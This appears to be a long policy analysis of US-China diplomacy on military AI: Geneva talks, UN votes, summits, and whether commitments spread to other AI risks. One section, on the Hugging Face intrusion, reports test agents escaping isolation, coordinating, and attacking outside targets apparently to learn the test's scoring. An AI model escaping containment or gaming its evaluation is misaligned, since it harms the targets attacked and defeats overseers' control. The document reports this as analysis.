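These seven cases are a biased sample. Historians write about agreements that led to something, and few people remember the proposals and promises that disappeared, so the success rate in any list of famous precedents is too high.

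One way to reduce the bias is to look at everything two rivals agreed at one meeting. China's list from Xi's September 2015 visit has 49 numbered items, including the hacking pledge and support for a climate deal in Paris. Some of the less famous ones went well. Both countries promised nearly complete bans on trading ivory and had followed through by the end of 2017. They also agreed to work together on a protected area in Antarctica's Ross Sea, which two dozen countries and the EU approved in October 2016. China had earlier resisted the idea, so this is another stalled proposal that succeeded after a major opponent changed its mind.

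Other items failed. The two presidents called an investment treaty a top economic priority, but it was never finished. The American list also prioritized a system for notifying each other of ballistic missile launches, and in 2024 Washington was still asking Beijing for one. Notification is simple, needs no inspectors and reveals little, since satellites detect the launches anyway. Moscow and Washington agreed on such notices in 1988.

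The successes on that list concern wildlife, the oceans and the climate, where neither side risked much militarily. The missile proposal is closest to military AI, and the same two governments discussed that simple measure for years without agreeing. It should therefore carry more weight than Paris, even though Paris is better known.

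## How have the two powers acted in international talks on military AI?

The United States and China have mostly not acted on their common ground in international talks. Both say that people should control weapons, but they have rarely voted for the same text, and neither has joined the push to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons now. The United States opposed that push at a UN conference in Geneva in the same week that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The UN has voted on human control of AI in nuclear command, the one military subject on which the two countries have published a shared promise. The United States voted against the resolution and China abstained.

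### The weapons convention in Geneva

The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons likely to cause needless suffering or harm civilians indiscriminately. Its 128 member states include the United States, China and Russia. Most of its rules are in separate protocols, such as one from 1995 that bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. The United States and China had both been developing such lasers, and both later joined the ban. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons would like to repeat that success.

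CCW member states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and since 2017 most of the work has taken place in a group of governmental experts. In 2023 they gave the group three years to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (CCW, 2025). The elements could therefore become a binding protocol or a voluntary code, or governments could shelve them.

The members decide by consensus, so a single country can block any decision. If each of the 128 members were 99% likely to accept a proposal, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would accept it would be only 28%. The rule keeps the major military powers in the talks because nobody can outvote them, but it also gives them little reason to compromise. Even routine business can be difficult. According to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring group, the members' annual meeting in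 November 2025 lasted 31 minutes, with no general debate.

### What the experts agreed

The Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (GGE on LAWS) worked from a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Its two main parts would prohibit autonomous weapons that can't be used in line with the laws of war and regulate the rest, for example by limiting their targets, operating time and area.

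The prohibitions would change little, because a weapon that can't be used lawfully is already illegal to use, so the regulations matter more. According to Al-Monitor (2026), the March draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". This phrase covers both the judgment required by the American directive on autonomous weapons and the control called for in the Chinese papers. The drone swarm in the earlier example would probably meet this standard as long as the officer can still call the drones back, since the officer has limited the targets, the time and the place.

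The draft was therefore fairly close in substance to what Washington and Beijing already say they do, and the bigger dispute was over whether it should become law. Washington had opposed a binding agreement for years before Trump returned to office. Common Dreams (2021) reported that an American official had told a meeting in Geneva that his government preferred a non-binding code of conduct. In March 2023, Breaking Defense (2023) expected the United States to argue for voluntary restraint again, a week after 33 countries in the Americas called for a binding treaty.

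In 2024, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that a legally binding agreement was necessary "when conditions are ripe", and in 2025 it said it would support negotiations when the conditions are "mature". Neither statement gives a test for when the conditions would be met. China can therefore side with the many countries that want a treaty while remaining free to say in any year that it is too early to negotiate one.

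The experts' last session ended on 4 September 2026. That morning, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that diplomats were unsure the group would agree on anything. The group did adopt a report by consensus, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The following week, In den Bosch told a preparatory meeting that the report included a description of the weapons, a requirement for human judgment and control, measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and provisions on who is accountable.

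Countries gave very different accounts of what they had accepted. In an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and had important paragraphs deleted. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It accepted that people should control these weapons, as long as each state decides how. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey said the references to human judgment and control created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control.

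Russia's statement shows a weakness in the Shenzhen understanding. A government that opposes every new rule on autonomous weapons can still endorse human control, because the phrase commits it to nothing until someone defines it. If the United States and China asked other countries to endorse only the phrase, nearly all of them might sign without much changing.

### The review conference of November 2026

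The members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the experts' work. Seven of them (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement. Support for negotiating had grown quickly. In 2025 Brazil and 41 other countries had told the CCW they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. By the end of the experts' session in March 2026 the number had passed 70, according to WILPF, a women's peace organization. By November around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report.

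The same report names the United States, Russia and Israel, but not China, among the countries that opposed the plan. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) adds that campaigners blamed Russia for most of the obstruction that week.

Early on 21 November, the conference agreed on a compromise under which the experts will have two more years to "elaborate" an instrument and will recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding agreement was "still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, regretted that the conference had not given a clear mandate to negotiate one.

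The United States gave up very little in the decision, because it had long accepted that the talks might produce a document of some kind and had objected to making it binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference presented the decision as the start of work on an actual instrument after a decade of discussion. The wording did change, since the old mandate covered only the elements of an instrument. But the United States had already described that mandate, in a submission to the UN, as directed towards "the ultimate goal of producing an instrument".

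Bessent had described the Shenzhen agreement on television about a day before the Geneva conference ended, but none of the accounts of the conference mentions it. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because a government can favour human control and dislike treaties. But American and Chinese diplomats could easily have read out a joint sentence on the agreement, which would have given other governments the written text that Shenzhen did not produce. There may not have been enough time, since diplomats in Geneva need instructions from their capitals. The next two years of talks will be a fairer test of whether the two governments use the agreement.

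### Votes in the General Assembly

No country has a veto in the UN General Assembly, which passes resolutions by majority vote, but these are not binding. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes each autumn, and the full Assembly votes again in December, usually with similar results. The table shows the First Committee's main votes on military AI since 2023.

| Year and subject | For | Against | Abstained | United States | China | Russia |
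|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, autonomous weapons | 164 | 5 | 8 | For | Abstained | Against |
| 2024, autonomous weapons | 161 | 3 | 13 | For | Abstained | Against |
| 2024, AI in the military domain | 165 | 2 | 6 | For | For | Against |
| 2025, autonomous weapons | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against | Abstained | Against |
| 2025, AI in nuclear command | 115 | 8 | 44 | Against | Abstained | Against |
| 2026, autonomous weapons | 163 | – | – | – | – | – |

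The 2026 figure comes from the ICRC's statement after the Geneva conference, which gives only the votes in favour.

The resolutions on autonomous weapons have become more demanding. The 2023 resolution asked the secretary-general to collect countries' views, and the 2024 one called for consultations in New York. By 2026, according to the ICRC, the resolution called on states to negotiate an instrument. The number of countries in favour has stayed at around 160, so the demand for negotiations doesn't seem to have reduced support much.

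China voted the same way on autonomous weapons resolutions from 2023 to 2025. The Biden administration voted for the resolutions, although it opposed a binding treaty, and the Trump administration voted against the one in 2025. It is hard to attribute the American votes to the US-China relationship, because the United States was already voting for these resolutions before Biden and Xi met in Lima and stopped after Trump took office.

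The United States and China voted the same way only once in the table, in 2024, on a resolution proposed by the Netherlands and South Korea. It said that international law applies to military AI throughout a system's life, and asked governments for their views on the opportunities and risks. It passed the committee shortly before the Lima meeting, so the promise about nuclear weapons that the two countries made there cannot have influenced the vote. Nearly every other country had already agreed, so the two powers are unlikely to have led others to support it.

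The 2025 resolution on nuclear command was the closest the UN has come to the Lima promise. Mexico and other countries without nuclear weapons wanted the nuclear powers to keep people in control of command systems that use AI, and to say so in their published policies. One might have expected a government that had already promised human control over nuclear use to vote for it.

Both governments had reasons not to vote for the resolution. It covered the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications, including the software that helps leaders judge a warning, while the Lima sentence covers only the decision to use the weapons. Nuclear powers also tend to resist being told how to run their arsenals by countries that have none. The vote therefore doesn't show that Washington or Beijing had gone back on its word. But if the Lima promise were setting a precedent, it should have shown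 in this vote, and neither government voted to extend the promise to others.

### The summits on responsible military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea also started a series of summits on what they call responsible AI in the military domain. The summits' texts are not legally binding, which should make it easier for rivals to endorse them.

At the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a short "call to action". Russia was not invited. The text said that people should remain responsible and accountable for decisions when armed forces use AI, and invited governments to write national policies. It set no limits and came almost two years before the Lima promise.

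The second summit took place in Seoul in September 2024. Its "blueprint for action" went further, covering risk assessments and the danger of AI helping terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction. It also called for human control and involvement in the use of nuclear weapons, including the steps that inform a leader's decision. About 60 countries endorsed it, including the United States, but about 30 of those attending did not, including China.

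Beijing gave no detailed public explanation. The nuclear passage is a likely reason, because it repeated language that the United States, Britain and France had used about their own arsenals in 2022 and that China had no part in writing. Two months later in Lima, Xi accepted a narrower version that left out the steps that inform the decision to use nuclear weapons. This suggests that Beijing will accept a limit when it helps write the wording and deals directly with Washington. That is good evidence for starting with the two powers, but it is less encouraging about the next step, when China would have to help bring in others.

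By the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, neither power was willing to sign. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a list of 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and thorough testing. The signatories included Britain, France, Germany and South Korea. Delegates told Reuters that strained relations between the United States and its European allies had made some governments reluctant to commit.

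The absence of the two powers is only one of several possible reasons endorsements fell from about 60 to 35. Some governments probably wanted to see what Washington would do. If so, joint endorsement does matter, because a major power that stays away gives smaller states a reason to do the same.

### The American declaration

Washington has also proposed rules of its own. At the summit in The Hague it published a *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, and in November 2023 it reissued it with other countries' endorsement. The declaration, which isn't legally binding, asks governments to have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses of military AI, train operators not to trust the systems blindly, test the systems thoroughly, and be able to switch off any that don't work as intended. Much of this resembles the Pentagon's own directive.

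The February version also said that states should keep humans in control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The November version left this out, which made the text easier for more governments to endorse but removed the part most obviously relevant to a war between nuclear powers.

In the end 58 countries endorsed the declaration, most of them American allies and partners. China and Russia did not. For China, endorsing it would have meant accepting an American text on a subject where Beijing says the UN should lead. The endorsing countries met near Washington in March 2024 and divided the follow-up work among themselves. Since Trump returned to office, his administration does not appear to have withdrawn from the declaration or done much with it. A government could still cite it, but it would be hard to persuade a new country to join when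 the United States refused to sign a similar text in A Coruña.

The table compares the four texts.

| Text | What it asks of people | Countries behind it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Remain responsible and accountable | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | Oversee risky systems and be able to switch them off | 58 | Yes, as author | No |
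| Seoul, September 2024 | Keep control over nuclear use and the steps that inform it | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Take responsibility for AI-powered weapons, within clear chains of command | 35 | No | No |

China signed only the least specific of the international statements on military AI. The United States signed the more detailed ones while Biden was president and then stopped. Neither country's record suggests that the November 2024 promise made it more willing to make commitments in international talks.

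### Could a two-power formula weaken a treaty?

Supporters of a binding treaty have reason to be wary of the Shenzhen formula because it deals with a different danger. Washington and Beijing mainly want to avoid a war neither chose, while the ICRC and the campaigners want to protect the people whom autonomous weapons might kill in any war. The ICRC argues in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* that users of such weapons probably won't know exactly who or what they will strike. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or target people, and to restrict the others.

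A promise to have a person launch every major operation would do none of this. An army could keep the promise and still use drones that kill anyone carrying a rifle, including a farmer with a hunting gun. The promise also would not apply to the armed groups and smaller armies that are starting to use such weapons in places like Sudan.

If the two strongest military powers described this as human control, other governments could adopt the same meaning and say they had done enough. Austria warned the preparatory meeting against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". A weak definition from two powers might be worse than many national ones, because countries that wanted a stricter rule would have to argue against an existing standard. Human Rights Watch (2026) had a similar concern about the experts' draft, and urged states to adopt it unchanged or strengthen it.

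A treaty on autonomous weapons would not bind the United States or China unless they joined it, and together they account for almost half of the world's military spending. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines has the same limit. After talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to produce a total ban in 1996, Canada invited willing countries to negotiate one outside the convention. More than 160 countries have joined, but not the United States, China or Russia. Russia has laid mines across Ukraine on a huge scale, and several of its European neighbours have since left the treaty because they feel threatened. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main powers could come under the same pressure, probably sooner, because a country that expects its enemy to use drone swarms will want its own.

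That reply is strong but incomplete, because the landmine treaty also affected countries outside it. The United States almost entirely stopped using these mines after 1991, and for several years its policy limited them to the Korean peninsula, although it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. Armies that fight alongside treaty members also have to consider what their partners are allowed to do. So a treaty can restrain outsiders in peacetime, but that restraint seems to weaken when a war makes the weapon useful.

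Campaigners have considered taking the issue outside the convention. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, pointed out in August that states had another procedural option if they couldn't agree on a mandate by consensus. The General Assembly would be the obvious alternative and more representative. The convention has 128 members and 163 countries voted for the 2026 resolution, so at least 35 of them have no say in the convention's decisions. Russia says that discussing the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive, and Britain and China also prefer to keep it in Geneva.

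Joint support from Washington and Beijing would help in either place, but it wouldn't be enough in Geneva. Suppose a binding protocol depended on five reluctant governments, including the United States and China, and each independently had an even chance of accepting it. The chance that all five would accept is about 3%. If the United States and China both agreed, the chance would rise to 12.5%. Russia alone could still block the text. The improvement could be larger if some governments are reluctant only because a bigger power is, and don't want to be the last one objecting.

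The two approaches can also coexist, depending on how Washington and Beijing word their promise. Trump described the limits as a minimum. If the two powers put that in writing and added that the limits did not prejudge the Geneva talks, other governments could cite the promise without accepting that it was enough. Washington and Beijing could also agree to sell armed drones only to buyers that make the same promise. That would extend the limits to armies that have not been persuaded at any summit, although buyers could turn to Turkey, Israel or Iran, which also export drones.

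## Would agreement on military AI spread to other AI risks?

Agreement on military AI would probably not spread to other AI risks by itself. So far, military commitments have come after broader steps. The 2024 promise on nuclear weapons followed the Geneva talks on AI in general, and the Shenzhen understanding followed the agreement on an incident channel. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that many observers read the 2024 nuclear promise as a sign that the AI dialogue could extend into wider strategic subjects.

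The Geneva talks came before the nuclear promise but didn't necessarily lead to it, since the promise may owe more to nuclear diplomacy. Still, given that order, nobody can yet point to another AI risk that the two governments took up because they had reached an agreement on weapons.

### Three ways it could happen

Officials who meet about one danger could add others. Suppose a small team at the US Treasury and another in Beijing agree on what counts as an AI incident. They would then have each other's phone numbers, a format for messages and some idea of what the other side will refuse to discuss. Adding a second subject would take a few more meetings, while starting from nothing could take a summit. Kelly and colleagues argue in their title for making such talks a habit. Bessent seems to expect something similar. He said in a speech on 10 November that the need "to engage in new areas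 of risk management" will grow as AI advances, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

A shared phrase could also move from one subject to another. China has already done this with "human control", applying it to weapons in its 2021 position paper and to AI in general in its 2023 proposals on AI governance. Phrases tend to get looser as they spread. After Shenzhen, the Indian news site Rediff ran the headline *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), which is more than Bessent had claimed. Looser wording is easier for other governments to adopt, but it also commits them to less.

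The last possibility is that smaller states follow a joint endorsement, and there is some evidence that they do. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, with China among more than 120 co-sponsors. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI skills, with the United States among more than 140 co-sponsors. Neither went to a vote. But both came before the nuclear promise and leave out military AI, so the two powers could already gather support for mild civilian texts without a military agreement.

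### What the Hugging Face intrusion changed

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

Babel's *A fear of AI has overshadowed wars in the US* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had tried to break into four other targets in May and June, including a US university's digital library and the statistics portal of Australia's public health insurer, and that they got into the Australian portal. Google and Meta also reported that models had got out of control in tests.

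Australia is an American ally, and its prime minister phoned OpenAI's chief executive to complain. China might have suspected a deliberate attack, the mistake the incident channel is meant to prevent. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing said in Channel 4 News' *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* (2026) that such incidents are more dangerous between countries that trust each other less.

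The two presidents had already agreed on the dialogue in May, so the incidents probably did more to shape the channel than to start the dialogue. Before July, a warning about runaway software would have been about a hypothetical problem. By September, every government could see that such an incident had happened and that one of the most capable companies in the world was responsible.

A warning reassures the other side much more if it arrives before that side detects the incident. Suppose China finds an intrusion from American computers and thinks there is a 30% chance that Washington ordered it. Washington then says a company lost control of its software. If an innocent government would send that message 80% of the time and a guilty one 60% of the time, the chance that Washington ordered the intrusion falls only to 24%. Now suppose the message comes before China has noticed anything. A guilty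 government would hardly ever expose its own operation, say 5% of the time, while an innocent one might send a warning half the time. The chance then falls from 30% to about 4%.

The 2026 cases show how hard it would be to send an early warning. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. In Australia the agents got in during June, and OpenAI discovered this in August and told the government in September. That warning was believable because OpenAI was reporting its own failure, but it was about three months late.

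A faster phone line between governments wouldn't be enough unless American companies also had to monitor their AI agents closely and report any escape immediately. Setting up such a line is the most promising route from a narrow agreement to wider rules, because a government that wants the line to work has a practical reason to regulate its own companies. Regulating them this way would require the Trump administration to accept some of the regulation it has resisted.

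### Cyberattacks, biological weapons and testing

Deliberate cyberattacks are a much harder subject than runaway agents. In early December 2026 the New York Times reported that hackers linked to China were suspected of using an AI tool called Artex to enter several US government agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI. Artex automates attacks, so hackers can move quickly between targets. The report came about two weeks after Shenzhen, according to HotNews.ro's *Sistemele informatice ale mai multor agenţii americane, sparte cu instrumente AI*. China's embassy in Washington said Beijing opposes hacking, accused others of using the issue to smear China, and called for new international cybersecurity norms.

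The military understanding would not forbid this operation, because a person presumably ordered it and it wasn't a major military action. Both countries spy through computer networks, and each would rather the other stopped first. For that reason, the 2015 pledge on commercial hacking left out spying for national security. Bessent's answer to AI attacks is also competitive, because it relies on American laboratories staying ahead.

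Biological weapons look more promising for agreement because the main fear is of terrorists, and neither government gains if a terrorist group makes a pathogen. In May Bessent presented the talks in these terms, saying a protocol would help "make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Fudan University observes that this moved the focus from military competition between the two states to a threat they share. Trump also told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons, using AI to check compliance.

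Such a shared fear has led to rules for every state before. In 2004 the United States and China joined a unanimous UN Security Council vote for Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to stop non-state groups from getting nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution on AI could require states to stop companies from giving dangerous biological help to anonymous users.

Many of the best Chinese models are open, so anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. Users can strip out the safeguards, and nobody can recall a copy. American companies publish some open models too, but open models matter more to China's strategy. A rule to keep biological knowledge out of terrorists' hands might therefore hurt Chinese companies more than American ones, which could make Beijing reluctant to accept it.

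Testing models before release falls in between. Exchanging methods requires little sacrifice, and a test of whether a model helps someone make a virus more dangerous should work equally well in both countries. But the two governments look for different things. Chinese regulators' checks include whether a public chatbot respects "core socialist values". Bessent has said the United States would put "U.S. values" into AI models and "roll those out to the world", according to Fudan University, which quotes an interview reported by Reuters. Officials could compare test results on viruses and leave values out, but that would show each government what the other's strongest models can do.

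### Washington against global rules

On 19 November, hours before he met Xi, Trump told the APEC leaders that the United States would "oppose any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said its bad elements needed careful management. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* contrasts this with Xi's call in the summer for more laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) also describes the two leaders' approaches as contrasting.

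A military understanding is unlikely to become the basis for global AI rules soon if the United States rejects such rules on the same day it reaches the understanding. Bessent also seemed to rule this out when he told CNBC that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that the AI race was a separate matter in which the United States had to stay ahead. An official who hoped the agreement would spread would have had good reason to present it as a first step.

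Trump's position may be softer than that speech suggests. According to Frudd, Trump was open to moderate safety rules after Shenzhen, though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He may object more to international bodies writing the limits than to the limits themselves. If so, the two presidents could widen their agreement considerably without it becoming global.

Political pressure inside the United States could also change his position. Babel reports that 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to join an international effort to limit the autonomous development of AI. But the same companies point to China as a reason to continue development. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both governments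 want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

China's enthusiasm for AI safety also has limits. According to Channel 4 News, many in China see American executives' warnings about human extinction as self-serving and an attempt to hold China back. They noticed that the head of Anthropic combined his latest warning with a request for continued limits on chip sales to China. Beijing is more interested in a warning system than in a slowdown.

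### Two offers to the rest of the world

The United States mostly offers other countries its products. In July 2025 Trump ordered a programme to export complete packages of American AI, from chips and data centres to models and security software. At home, his administration prefers voluntary commitments. In September 2026 the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits, which the Associated Press described as self-policing. A country that buys the package gets the strongest technology available, along with whatever safeguards American companies have chosen.

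The weakness of this offer is that it would make governments dependent on the United States. The chip rule of 16 November showed that Washington can change the terms for buyers in Malaysia or Brazil because of its contest with China. A government that runs its hospitals on American models has to consider whether Washington could do the same to it.

China offers other countries a say in the rules, along with technology that is often free. In October 2023 Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative, a list of principles that calls for AI to stay under human control and for developing countries to have a stronger voice. It also opposes exclusive groups formed to hold other countries back, a point plainly aimed at American export controls. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China suggested basing in Shanghai. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental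 dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's foreign ministry as saying the two countries should improve AI governance for the "common welfare of the international community".

Open models probably make this offer more attractive than the principles do. They cost little or nothing to use, and Fudan University expects related tools and cloud services to spread with them. A government can run an open model on its own machines, where Beijing can't switch it off, but the model would still reflect the choices its Chinese developers made in training, including what it says about politics. An organisation based in Shanghai would also give China influence over its work that other members might resent.

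The American and Chinese offers are each partly an attempt to set global defaults, so a promise about weapons gives neither government a reason to withdraw its own. A country that accepts the American package may end up with American testing standards, while a neighbour that accepts the Chinese one ends up with Chinese standards. The two powers could agree never to let a machine start a war and still leave the rest of the world with two sets of rules for other uses of AI.

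### The UN panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts assess the evidence and publish a yearly report, which governments discuss at the Dialogue. The panel is not allowed to prescribe policy in its reports. Neither body's mandate covers military AI, so Washington and Beijing couldn't extend the Shenzhen understanding through the UN's main forum on AI even if they wanted to.

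The Assembly created both without a vote, but in September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. Two of the members are American, but an American diplomat called the panel an overreach. China voted in favour and has repeatedly said that the UN should be the main place for AI governance.

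Washington's objection has some merit. A body of 193 states moves slowly, as the talks on autonomous weapons show, and many of its members would be regulating an industry they don't have. But a panel that can only publish reports has nothing close to central control. China's support also carries little risk, since most UN members share its complaints about American dominance and the panel can't restrict Chinese companies.

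The record on civilian AI suggests what the two powers can and can't endorse together.

| Date | Text or decision | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| March 2024 | General Assembly resolution on trustworthy AI | Author | Co-sponsor |
| July 2024 | General Assembly resolution on building AI skills | Co-sponsor | Author |
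| February 2025 | Paris summit statement on inclusive AI | Refused | Endorsed |
| February 2026 | Vote on the UN panel's members | Against | For |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit declaration on AI | Endorsed | Endorsed |

The United States and China disagree mostly when a text creates a body that might later acquire powers, or when, as in Paris, the Trump administration dislikes the politics of the wording. Both will sign a statement that AI should be safe. They could also sign the Shenzhen understanding if it stayed a statement, but a body to define "major military actions" or hear complaints would probably meet the same American objection as the panel.

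### Different officials and different laws

A sceptic could argue that military and civilian AI are separate problems. Presidents command armies, but they need a law or a company's consent to delay a civilian model. Congress also divides the work. The two bills on human responsibility for military AI that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June 2026 concern the armed forces, not the companies that sell chatbots.

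The talks with China are divided in the same way. While Trump and Xi were in Shenzhen, officers from both navies met in Shanghai to review the rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and chose topics for 2027. Another military group had met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) describes both meetings as efforts to avoid miscalculation, but the agendas it reports do not include AI. The AI talks therefore do not include the officers who know what a drone can do by itself.

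This objection is right about the institutions but less so about the technology, because armies increasingly use models built for civilians. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic was over a commercial model, and the Chinese researchers who simulated battles in 48 seconds used a DeepSeek model. Banks and air forces can both use a test of whether a model will stop when told to. If American and Chinese trade officials developed such a test together, military officers could adopt it without negotiating one of their own. This is another reason to expect civilian talks to influence military ones.

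The naval meetings would be the easiest place to test whether agreement would spread. They already happen every year and deal with collisions and near misses, and more of the craft involved will be uncrewed. If officers put uncrewed vessels on the 2027 agenda, they would extend an existing military practice to AI, which trade officials are badly placed to do.

### States that had no say

In 2024 a UN advisory body examined seven international AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Only seven countries took part in all of them, and 118 took part in none, most of them in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. Rules that began as a deal between the US and Chinese presidents would start with only two countries. Trump told reporters after Shenzhen that the United States was first in AI and China second, and suggested that no other country was close.

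India has complained for decades that the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanently divides the world into states that can have the bomb and states that can't. Jaswant Singh, soon to be its foreign minister, made this argument in a 1998 Foreign Affairs essay titled "Against Nuclear Apartheid". Resolution 1540 met a similar objection in 2004, when India and Pakistan, among others, questioned whether 15 Security Council members should make law for everyone. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, warned in 2025 that AI must not become the privilege of a few countries.

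Governments that object to who writes the rules may also want to avoid the rules themselves. India voted against the UN's 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons, which nearly every developing country supported. Other governments have wanted stricter limits than Washington and Beijing do. West African states meeting in Freetown, Sierra Leone, in April 2024 called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Southeast Asian defence ministers issued their own joint statement on military AI in February 2025, well before Shenzhen. These governments would not be following the two powers, and some would have to lower their demands to reach agreement with Washington and Beijing.

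The legitimacy objection is weakest against a pledge about nuclear launch, because such a pledge limits only the two countries that make it. The objection gets stronger as the agreement extends to other AI risks. Under a US-China rule on which models companies may publish, a hospital in Nairobi that uses a free Chinese model because it can't afford an American one would lose that model. Kenya would have had no say in whether the risk of biological weapons justified the loss.

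The two powers could reduce the problem by showing other governments a draft while it can still be changed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gained support that way in 1968, when countries without nuclear weapons won better terms on civilian reactors. An AI agreement might offer access to computing power, or help with testing models in local languages. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the APEC meeting that the lack of global governance was an "enormous risk" and that it was past time to build international frameworks, according to Daily Sabah. Many governments would probably welcome a draft from Washington and Beijing if they could still influence it.

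## Could like-minded democracies lead instead?

Democracies could lead on rules for civilian AI, and in some areas already do, but they are badly placed to lead on military AI. Their two main legal texts, the Council of Europe's AI convention and the EU's AI Act, exclude military uses. The United States, which has the most to contribute, now opposes binding rules. The countries most likely to go to war by accident because of an AI error would not be in the same coalition.

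### The case for starting with democracies

Cohen and Fontaine proposed in Foreign Affairs (2020) that 12 "techno-democracies", including the United States, Japan, India, Finland and Israel, should meet regularly. The group would be informal and grow to about 20 members within five years. Their model was the G7, which began in 1973 when an American Treasury secretary invited three European finance ministers to talk in the White House library. Members would share information about supply chains and write common rules for technologies such as facial recognition.

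Facial recognition shows why shared values might allow deeper rules. Suppose a group of democracies agreed that police need a judge's permission to search a crowd for a face. That rule protects people only where judges can refuse. The United States and China could agree to the same rule, but it would change little in Xinjiang, where Chinese authorities use the technology to monitor Uighurs.

Bradford's version of the argument, in Foreign Affairs (2023), relies on the size of the market. Companies often apply EU rules worldwide, as they have with privacy law, and she calls this the Brussels Effect. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, threatened to pull ChatGPT out of the EU over its planned AI law, then reversed himself within days. Bradford wanted Washington and Brussels to write joint standards, and a company would find a transatlantic market even harder to leave than the EU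 alone.

Democracies can also see more easily whether their partners comply, because courts, legislatures and newspapers in each country expose much that inspectors would otherwise have to find. And a coalition does not have to wait for Beijing, which has twice called off talks with Washington over Taiwan.

### What democracies have built so far

The most formal result is a treaty from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. The treaty requires governments to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). For example, people should know when they are dealing with a machine and be able to complain if an AI system violates their rights.

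The convention is not yet in force. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the EU, the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and Ukraine. Only the EU had ratified it, in May. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member. If four more ratifications arrived in December 2026, it would take effect on 1 April 2027 at the earliest. The landmine treaty, which also began with a group of willing states, needed 40 ratifications and still took effect 15 months after it opened for signature.

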